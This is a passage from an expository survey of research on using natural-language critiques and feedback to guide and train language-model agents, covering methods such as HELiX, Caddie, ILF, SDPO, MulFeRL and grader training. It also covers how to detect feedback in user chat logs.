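Xu and colleagues tested this on Battleship and Minesweeper, with 20 turns per game. In Battleship, the agent is told whether each shot hit and the size of any ship hit, and it sees an updated map. HELiX earned more of the hidden reward in both games than the same model using reasoning to choose one action at a time, and the gap was especially large in Minesweeper. HELiX also beat a version of itself without the second step.

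HELiX used 4.0 times as much text as the simpler method in Battleship and 3.7 times as much in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The games also don't show that comments beat scores, because every agent received the same comments.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantee requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true one, that the agent can interpret the comments, and that the comments are unbiased. Feedback is unbiased if the true hypothesis gets the lowest average penalty for every action. Occasional misunderstandings are harmless because they average out.

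Systematic errors don't average out over more rounds. If the true hypothesis's average penalty can be $\Delta$ above the minimum, the bound on regret rises by an amount of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ in every round. With $\Delta = 0.01$, that is about 0.1 per round before constant factors, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1.

Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the model's candidates included the true hypothesis at about 96 per cent of steps. This supports the assumptions, but the case was easy because the comments came from a program that knew where the ships were.

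A language model acting as critic can be wrong in the same direction every time. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes a search for the best machine-learning model for a dataset, in which the critic, Llama-3.1-8B, proposed a new configuration each round. The search scored each one on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every round, the critic repeated that a method called LightGBM had done well, scoring 0.930, yet its proposals drifted away from LightGBM and their scores fell, eventually to 0.651. The search kept the best configuration it had found, so the final result was unharmed, but an agent that trusted the latest advice would have ended up with a worse one. This was a single run, chosen as an illustration.

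The assumption that the learner can interpret feedback is also doubtful for language models. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to use external feedback fully. The study ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find the cause. Different sampling strategies helped only a little.

The correct hypothesis may also be missing from those the learner considers. For example, a charging robot that considers only rooms and distances can't learn that cooking matters.

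### How good are models at judging actions?

Zhong, Misra and colleagues used GPT-4 as a critic for agents that follow instructions in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024). GPT-4 read text records of an agent's behaviour, 20 steps at a time, and listed the steps that had helped. The researchers trained a much smaller model to make the same judgements, then trained the agent to imitate the actions that the smaller model approved.

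For comparison, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the actions itself and trained the agent to imitate those, with the same limit on how much GPT-4 could write. ALFWorld is a simulated household, ScienceWorld a set of simulated science experiments, and Touchdown a navigation task using street photographs. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
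|---|---|---|---|
| Human or program demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plus the agent's own approved actions | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after one round in the new environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

The critic's approval helped the agent in all three environments, while GPT-4's own choices made it worse in two. Zhong and colleagues explain that judging an action is easier than producing one when there are many options, as in ScienceWorld, because the critic has to consider only the action it is given. That is plausible, but the gap between the two methods was 8.1 points in both ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld has fewer actions.

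These results are more about detailed scores than critiques. The agent learned from a yes or no for each step, which is more informative than a verdict on the whole attempt. Zhong and colleagues also trained a critic that explained its judgements. It judged steps about as accurately, but its explanations were for people to check, and the agent did not learn from them.

Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, measured accuracy directly by comparing models' feedback with that of an optimal policy. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the four text models they tested, got these percentages right:

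| Environment | Which of two actions is better? | Is this action the best one? | What is the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Rooms with a key and a door | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Four connected rooms | 75 | 81 | 78 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Crafting game | 89 | 91 | 78 |
| Robot arm lifting an object | 56 | 46 | 0 |

R1 struggled with the robot arm, where positions and movements are continuous numbers. It did little better on comparisons than guessing, which would get half of them right. It could state the rules of the movement but often miscalculated where the arm would end up. Image-reading models reached 82 per cent on comparisons but still almost never named the right movement.

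Some errors came from a wrong idea of the goal, or in Xu and colleagues' terms, the wrong hypothesis about the reward. In the cliff game, the only aim is to arrive in the fewest steps, but R1 sometimes rejected the best move because it treated staying well away from the edge as important.

Smaller models tended to call actions wrong and to prefer whichever of two actions came first, the kind of bias that Xu and colleagues' assumption excludes. This bias inflates some of their scores. For example, Llama 3.1 8B judged single actions correctly 78 per cent of the time in the game with the key and the door. The game has five actions, so if one is best in each situation, a model that called every action wrong would score 80 per cent.

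### An accurate critic can still do harm

A critic that interrupts an agent at work can help only if the agent recovers from its mistakes more often than the interruption spoils good work. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as

$$\Delta\text{Success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is how often the agent fails without the critic, $r$ is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and $d$ is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The critic helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

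The critic was a small model that predicted whether an agent's run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it would rate the step from the failing run as riskier 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to what the agent read.

On questions that require several facts, these interruptions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 per cent to at most 38.5 per cent. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost nothing under the best setting. The critic predicted failure well for both agents, so the difference came mainly from how they responded to interruptions.

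Interrupting did help where agents usually failed anyway. In a trial on household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time, with $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The formula gives a gain of $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or about 4.5 percentage points. With the same $r$ and $d$, the success rate of an agent that fails half the time would fall by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the failure rate, $r$ and $d$ on about 50 tasks before using a critic.

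The critic gave only a warning, without explaining what was wrong. A more detailed comment might be less disruptive, but the formula applies to it too.

### Training a critic on the agent's results

Caddie is a training method that rewards a critic for helping the agent succeed, whether or not an expert would agree with its comments. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, stop a language-model agent at a random point in a task. The critic writes 16 different comments on the work so far. For each one, the agent continues from the same point with that comment in view, and the program records whether it succeeds. Comment $i$ gets the reward

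$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)})$$

which is its average result over $N$ continuations. The main experiments use $N = 1$, so $R_i$ is 1 or 0. As in the robot training with relabelled failures, training then reinforces whatever scored above its group's average, which here means the comments that led to success. The agent itself doesn't change.

After training, the agent decides when to ask for a comment, up to three times per task. MuSiQue consists of questions that require combining two to four facts, which the agent looks up either in 20 supplied passages or on Wikipedia. The critic in the last column is a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with a Qwen3-4B agent. The table shows success rates in per cent:

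| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Caddie critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with passages | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with Wikipedia | 10.4 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue with passages | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue with passages | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

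Being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee giving useful comments on it. Kimi K3 is a much stronger model than the 4B critic, but without training as a critic, its comments lowered the success of two agents, one of which was Kimi K3 itself. The trained 4B critic helped both agents, although it had never worked with them.

The benefit largely did not carry over to a set of web-search questions, where the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success from 48.8 to 44.5 per cent and the one trained on Wikipedia raised it only slightly. The two agents also seemed to need different advice. The small agent tended to stop searching too soon and did best when the critic suggested something specific to look for, while the larger agent tended to keep searching and did best when told to answer. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that the agents chose when to ask, so these patterns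 don't establish that the advice caused the results.

In self-contained tasks, such as maths problems, a critic with this reward can learn to write out the whole solution for the agent to copy. Xu and colleagues' table lists this as a demonstration, the easiest feedback to learn from, but the critic is then doing the task for the agent.

Polezhaev and colleagues got the best results by combining scores and comments, and they don't claim that comments are better. Training the Qwen3-4B agent directly on its own successes and failures gave a success rate of 49.7 per cent on MuSiQue with passages, slightly more than the untrained agent reached with its critic. Adding a new critic, trained on the improved agent, raised success to 63.6 per cent.

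The original critic, trained on the agent before it improved, added only 2 points to the improved agent, while the new critic added 13.9. A critic's comments can therefore become outdated as the agent learns. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses this by training the critic and the agent together. Its critic sees the official score and may offer at most two suggestions and no praise.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes an earlier method that also rewards a model for how well another model does with its advice. Unlike Caddie's critic, which always has some behaviour to comment on, the advisor often gives its advice before the other model has started. By the tests given earlier, such advice is closer to an instruction than to feedback.

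## How does a critique change a language model?

A critique in the prompt can help a model with its current task. The next person to ask the same question benefits only if training has changed the model's weights, and training a model to revise its answers doesn't reliably improve its first answers. Song and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer a question, read a much larger model's critique and answer again, rewarding both answers. Second answers improved, but in most tests first answers were no better than after training without critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, 35 per cent of first answers were right, compared with 37 per cent after training without critiques.

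To change a language model, a critique has to become a training signal for the model's original answer. Researchers have done this by training the model on a revised answer, using the critique to correct the original answer piece by piece, and training a reward model on critiques.

### Revising an answer and imitating the result

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) calls its method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

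1. A model reads a post $c$ and writes a summary $x_0$.
2. A person writes a comment $f$ on the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new summaries.
4. For each new summary, a model answers whether it incorporates the comment. The program keeps the summary $x_1^\star$ with the highest probability of a "Yes".
5. The program trains a model to write $x_1^\star$ when it sees only the post, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(x_1^\star \mid c)$.

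The comment is used only in steps 3 and 4. Scheurer and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the version of GPT-3 that wrote and revised the summaries, so they trained the basic GPT-3 model on the revised summaries.

After GPT-3 was trained with ILF on 5,000 posts, people preferred its summary to a human-written one 31.3 per cent of the time. When it was trained on human-written summaries instead, the figure was 28.9 per cent. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in each figure, but it is surprising that the rewrites did as well, because the human-written summaries were better. The rewrites seem to have been easier for GPT-3 to imitate. A reward model trained on people's choices between summaries raised the win rate to 50.8 per cent when it was used to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. Comments and comparisons therefore seem to teach the model partly different things.

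Much of the improvement in the rewrites came from simply asking for another try. In a separate test, people compared several kinds of rewrite with the original summaries and judged whether each one fixed the main point of the comment:

| Rewrite | Preferred to the original (%) | Fixed the main point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| With the comment | 63.9 | 49.6 |
| With the comment, best of five | 69.1 | 57.4 |

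Even the best rewrites missed the main point of the critique more than 40 per cent of the time. Training on such a rewrite teaches the model the rewrite's other changes, but not what the person asked for.

The method fails if the reviser can't act on a comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to delete up to three named words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, while the next largest, with 6.7 billion, did so 8.2 per cent of the time. Models have since improved so much that size is no longer a good guide to whether they can act on a comment, and most of the later experiments below use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

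The wording of the comments seems to have mattered too. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers wrote the comments themselves, and 100 were enough to produce a model that beat the one that had written the original summaries. With comments from hired annotators, 100 were not enough. The researchers suspect the difference arose because their own comments often said what the new summary should include.

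### Re-scoring the original answer

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback without asking for a rewrite. In its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a copy of the model reads the feedback and then goes back over the original answer. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, the program checks how likely the copy would have been to write the same thing. The copy is the self-teacher and the original is the student. Training works as follows:

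1. The student answers a question $x$ several times.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$ on each answer $y$, such as an error message from running the code.
3. The program gives the self-teacher the question, the feedback and a request to solve the question correctly. If another of the student's attempts succeeded, the program includes that answer too.
4. The program computes the probability of each possible next token in $y$, with and without the extra information, and moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

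The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \text{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are the same. The stopgrad operator holds the self-teacher fixed during the update, since training could otherwise reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

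The update raises or lowers the probability of each possible token $\hat y$ according to its advantage:

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In the paper's example, someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answers with `range(1, n + 1)` and receives the comment "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so the code should have been `range(1, n)`. The self-teacher's probabilities differ from the student's almost only at the faulty part of the code, even though the comment didn't mention `range` or adding 1.

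Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 90 per cent and the closing bracket 10 per cent, and that the comment reverses these probabilities. The plus sign then has an advantage of $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, and the bracket has an advantage of about $+2.2$. The word `return` has an advantage of about 0 because it is almost certain with or without the comment.

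Hübotter and colleagues compare SDPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above their group's average, as in the robot training with relabelled failures. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If two of eight answers succeed, every token in a failed answer, including `return`, gets an advantage of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$.

The example also shows that SDPO doesn't check whether a comment is right before training on it. Most people would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n, so the comment adds a requirement that wasn't in the question. A model trained on it might leave n out for someone who wants n included. SDPO has no equivalent of the near-scope prompts in Stephan and colleagues' C3PO, which show a model where a comment doesn't apply.

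Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of them before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers as GRPO to reach GRPO's final score. A method close to revising and imitating trained the student on the self-teacher's successful answers. It reached 42.7 per cent and needed twice as many generated answers per training step as SDPO.

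Part of SDPO's gain comes from correcting each token separately. When the researchers averaged the advantages into one number per answer, SDPO did worse but still beat GRPO, so the feedback also helps without detailed corrections. They then varied what the self-teacher could read besides the question:

| Extra information for the self-teacher | Student's accuracy after 60 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Messages from running the code | 39.9 |
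| A correct answer from another attempt | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed answer | 44.5 |

The messages helped most when combined with a correct answer, so the headline result doesn't measure the effect of comments alone. Showing the self-teacher the failed answer made it more likely to repeat the mistake. Before training, 30 per cent of its new answers received the same message as the failed answer, compared with 10 per cent when it couldn't see that answer.

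SDPO adds little computation, because the self-teacher only scores an existing answer. But the self-teacher has to be capable enough to use the feedback. With a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The self-teacher also has to be stable. When it was the latest version of the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. With a self-teacher that changed slowly, accuracy reached about 50 per cent. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found something similar in a chemistry test, where a frozen teacher worked best and a teacher that kept pace with the student left the student less accurate than before training.

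### When the self-teacher gives bad lessons

In chemistry, SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's and more often correct, which Hübotter and colleagues take as a sign of efficient reasoning. Shorter answers are less desirable in mathematics. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reasoning model on 100 problems that it found hard. Without help, the model averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer, used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" about 180 times and was right 30 per cent of the time. With a full solution in its prompt, it averaged under 1,900 tokens, used such words about nine times and was right 98 per cent of the time.

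Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers, written either by the model alone or with the solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent after training on the answers it had written alone, and to 20.2 per cent after training on those written with the solution in view. In the second case, the model had learned the confident style of someone who already knows the answer, and no longer tended to doubt a step and go back.

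SDPO caused similar damage when the self-teacher read full solutions. Performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 per cent, while GRPO brought a small improvement. The damage was smaller when the self-teacher read only the final write-up, without the reasoning. A critique usually reveals less than a solution, so it may do less harm, but these experiments did not use critiques.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a step towards the self-teacher under SDPO's loss can make the student worse, even if the self-teacher is better than the student on average. The proof uses a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer. The table gives invented probabilities for such a choice, and its last two columns show the student after one small step under SDPO's loss and under the paper's alternative, DistIL.

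| Answer | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 13% | 15% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 52% | 54% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The student writes mediocre answers far more often than the self-teacher does, so an SDPO step mainly takes probability away from them. Most of that probability goes to bad answers, because the student already writes them three times as often as excellent ones. A student that copied this self-teacher completely would improve, but SDPO makes a new self-teacher for each batch of answers, so the student may never copy one completely.

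DistIL instead trains the student to give high probability to the tokens the self-teacher would write. A small step then moves each probability part of the way to the self-teacher's, so the average reward rises whenever the self-teacher is better. DistIL also uses later disagreements between the student and the self-teacher to adjust earlier choices, whereas an SDPO update corrects a wrong formula where it appears but not the earlier decision that led to it. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, DistIL generally beat SDPO in science, coding and mathematics. DistIL only needs examples of what the teacher would write, so the teacher could be another model or a human expert.

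*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher can pass on preferences that the feedback did not motivate and leave much of the feedback's guidance unused. To isolate the feedback's effect, the method compares the teacher's predictions before and after the teacher reads it, and treats the feedback as evidence for or against each possible next token.

The other problem is that an error message may show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation performed worse with such messages when the model rarely succeeded. Having the teacher first explain the failure and store the lesson recovered much of the lost performance. This fits the SDPO result that messages helped most alongside a correct answer.

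### Rewarding second attempts

The method that Song and colleagues call RLTF-SD combines revision with scores. The model answers a question $x_0$, reads a critique and writes a second answer $y_1$. Training then changes the probability of $y_1$ given only the original question, so that the model learns to write the better answer first. The weight on the second answer is

$$A = R(x_0, y_1) - b$$

where $R$ is the score and $b$ is the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right, a correct second answer gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets $-0.25$. Using the average of the second answers for $b$ would cause a problem when the critiques work very well, because if every second answer were right, every weight would be 0. ILF amounts to giving a good rewrite a weight of 1 and ignoring the rest. Song and colleagues found that imitating only the correct second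 answers worked less well than their method.

They also tried training the model to predict the critique itself. Given the question and its own answer, the model learns to write what the critic wrote, on top of the usual training on scores. This keeps the whole wording of the comment, although it never tells the model what the right answer is. The argument for it is that when few answers succeed, scores give little to learn from, whereas every critique gives something. The table shows first answers without any critique at test time:

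| Test | Trained on scores only | Trained on second attempts | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (% right) | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path in a grid (% right) | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, competition problems (% right) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench, story writing (1 to 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods helped most on the puzzles, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and much less in mathematics. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct, learning from second attempts worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered.

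*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) makes a similar case for prediction in agents that act in an environment. In its analysis, a self-teacher that had read the environment's feedback brought only modest improvement, so the method also trains the model to predict that feedback.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only for questions on which every attempt fails, where the model learns nothing from GRPO. The model answers each question eight times, and a program called a verifier checks each final answer. If only some are right, training uses GRPO as usual. If all eight are wrong, the critic, GPT-4o, writes one critique of the group, stating the main problem and the steps to fix it. The model then tries eight more times with the critique in its context, and gets one more round if those all fail too.

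The critique leads to training only if at least one new answer is correct. If only some are correct, GRPO compares them with the rest. If all are correct, GRPO has nothing to compare, so a separate loss raises the probability of the new answers relative to the failed ones. If every round fails, the model doesn't train on that question.

A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.3 per cent on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning before training. It averaged 61.2 per cent after GRPO, 61.5 after SDPO, 62.8 after training to predict critiques and 68.4 after MulFeRL. SDPO was hardly better than GRPO here, though it led in coding. The training questions were all mathematics, where self-distillation can make a model lose useful doubt.

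In MulFeRL, the comment stays in view when training reinforces an answer, yet the model also improves at answering without comments. This is hard to explain because Song and colleagues found that rewarding second answers with the critique still in view barely improved first answers, which is why they train on the original question alone. Li and colleagues place the comment in a fixed slot inside the model's reasoning, and replacing that slot with an ordinary prompt lowered the AIME 2024 score by 3.3 points. The slot may help the model improve even when no comment is given, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

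### Training the grader on comments

Developers can also train a reward model on comments, in which case the model that writes the answers never reads them. This approach suits tasks such as story writing, where no program can check the result.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 simulated the human expert. The grader started as a copy of the model being trained, so it was much weaker than the expert.

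The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. On a 100-point scale, this raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and they used these gains as the ceiling for other methods. Training against the untrained grader achieved 8 per cent of that gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans. After that, the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

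The best method updates the grader as training goes on:

1. The expert writes comments on a few thousand outputs, and the program fine-tunes the grader on them.
2. The model trains against the grader's scores for several hundred steps.
3. The expert comments on a fresh sample of the model's latest outputs.
4. The program fine-tunes the grader again, and training continues from step 2.

In one version, the grader learns to reproduce the expert's full written assessment, including the score. In another, the program shows the grader the expert's assessment and asks it to grade the story in its own words. The program discards any result that mentions the expert's assessment, then trains the grader to write the remaining assessments without seeing the expert's. This is self-distillation again, applied to the grader instead of the model that writes the stories.

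The researchers ran the second version with the expert's full assessments and with the comments alone, without the scores. Either way, it closed about 80 per cent of the gap for stories, as did the first version with the same amount of data. An expert who can explain what is good and bad about a story may therefore not need to score it. With about six times as many comments, the first version closed the whole gap.

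A grader trained only to predict the expert's scores, without comments, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update, although it had as much data as the largest comment-trained version. But this grader also gave its scores without writing any reasoning, so some of the difference may come from the missing reasoning rather than the missing comments.

Putting comments into the grader's prompt took less compute but worked less well. A marking guide based on the expert's comments, or a few examples of the expert's marking, closed at most 35 per cent of the gap. For the experiment plans, neither did better than the untrained grader. All these experiments used one or two runs per method, and a human expert might be less consistent than a language model.

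*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers make the correct choice with a flawed critique. In one example, the reward model picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique describes both as factually correct. A person had preferred the same answer because the other one wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on a weak king. The critique was flawed in 26 per cent of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent of those made by a model with 7 billion parameters.

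The remedy is to compare the model's critique with a person's. A language model extracts the main points from both and computes their overlap with the F1 score, which balances how many of the person's points the critique covers against how many of the critique's points match. If the person makes three points and the critique makes four, two of them matching, the F1 score is 0.57. If the critique makes eight points and two match, it is 0.36, so listing every possible fault doesn't pay. The reward is

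$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and F1 is above 0.5} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and F1 is 0.5 or lower} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a sound critique. Human critiques are scarce, so a second model learns to predict this bonus and applies it to examples that have none. The person's comment is feedback on the two answers, but for the reward model it is closer to a demonstration of good criticism.

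The 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 63.4 per cent of the time when trained with critiques and 61.6 per cent without them, averaged over seven tests. The paper gives the first average as 64.8 per cent, which doesn't match its results for the seven tests. Critiques had a larger effect on the language models trained with these reward models. AI judges preferred the answers of the language model whose reward model had learned from critiques 52 per cent of the time and the other model's answers 39 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. The extra critique step added 17 to 26 per cent to training time.

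### What reaches the model, and what a wrong comment does

The methods differ in how much of a comment gets into the weights and in how far they rely on it being right:

| Method | What the model trains on | Main extra cost | Effect of a wrong comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate (ILF) | A whole rewritten answer | Several rewrites per answer | The model learns a rewrite that follows the comment |
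| Re-score the answer (SDPO) | A correction for each token | Reading each answer again | Correct tokens become less likely |
| Second attempts with scores (RLTF-SD, MulFeRL) | Whole new answers, each with a score | At least one more answer and a critic | The new attempt may fail and earn no credit |
| Comments for the grader | A score for each answer | Thousands of comments from an expert | The grader may misjudge many later answers |

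SDPO keeps the most detail about where the mistake was, because its correction applies to the tokens the comment is about. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* points out that a method that trains on a new answer needs one more generation per example and teaches the model from a response that the comment doesn't describe. A new answer also changes many things that the comment didn't criticize. But a program or a person can check a new answer before the model learns from it, whereas SDPO doesn't check the self-teacher's corrections this way.

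Li and colleagues tested how much the critic's quality matters by training the model with better and worse critics. GRPO, which uses no comments, averaged 61.2 per cent on the same tests.

| Critic | SDPO | Predicting critiques | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker than the model | 57.9 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| The untrained model itself | 60.1 | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 66.8 |
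| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 68.4 |

With the weakest critic, SDPO and predicting critiques both did worse than training without comments. MulFeRL still did no worse than GRPO, probably because a bad comment leads to failed attempts, and a group of failed attempts doesn't change the model. This protection depends on a verifier, which exists for mathematics and code but not for stories. ILF has a weaker check because it selects rewrites that follow the comment, whether or not the comment was right.

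A grader learns from thousands of comments, so a few careless ones should matter less. In Ye and Benton's experiment, the expert's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, and training on its judgements still worked. A consistent bias would do more harm, as it does in Xu and colleagues' theory. If the expert always preferred sad endings, the grader would learn to reward them, and the model would write more and more of them.

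## Is a user's follow-up message feedback or a new instruction?

Researchers asked the experts who trained the story grader for comments, but most chatbot users comment only because they want something else from the chatbot. They reply to an answer with "that's wrong", "shorter, please" or "now do it in French", and a training program has to separate the messages that judge the answer from those that ask for something new.

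### Sorting the messages

The table sorts five messages by whether the user is judging the previous answer or changing the task. The fifth is a real message from the chat logs studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025).

| Message | Judges the last answer? | Changes the task? | What training would wrongly learn from a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | yes | no | Read as a new request, it teaches nothing, and the mistake stays |
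| "Shorter, please", after a request for one paragraph brought three | yes | no | Read as a new request, it leaves the model free to ignore length limits |
| "Shorter, please", after "Summarise this article" | mildly | yes, it adds a limit | Read as a judgement alone, it makes every summary short |
| "Now do it in French" | hardly | yes | Read as a judgement, it teaches the model to answer English requests in French |
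| "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" | yes, with praise | yes, it asks for more | Read as a complaint, it counts against steps the user liked |

"Shorter, please" appears twice because its meaning depends on the original request. Of the four tests given earlier, the most useful here is whether the user would have sent a different message if the answer had been different. Someone who asks for a French version would probably have done so after any decent English answer, which suggests the request is a new instruction. It is also weak evidence that the content was acceptable, because few people ask for a translation of an answer they think is wrong.

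### How much feedback do conversations contain?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Those 77 contained 101 pieces of feedback:

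| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and said how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without saying more | 13 |
| Praised the answer | 9 |

The two largest groups look most like instructions, since a rephrased request is still a request.

A language model, Mixtral, then searched for the same feedback. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human labels, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. Many of the false alarms were debatable. In one conversation a model explained how it worked, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for missing detail, whereas the human reader labelled it a new question.

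Mixtral extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole collection, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers 69 to 81.5 per cent of the time. But the original models had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any collection of decent chat answers might have helped.

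Estimates of how common feedback is vary enormously, even for one source. WildChat is a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. Three groups have sorted its follow-up messages:

- Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups, or 92 per cent.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the messages. About 36 per cent of follow-ups retried the request with some feedback, 2 per cent were praise and 55 per cent were new requests. The rest repeated the request and added nothing.
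- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had another model sort 10,000 follow-ups and found that 17 per cent were complaints and 1 per cent praise. The other 82 per cent were neutral.

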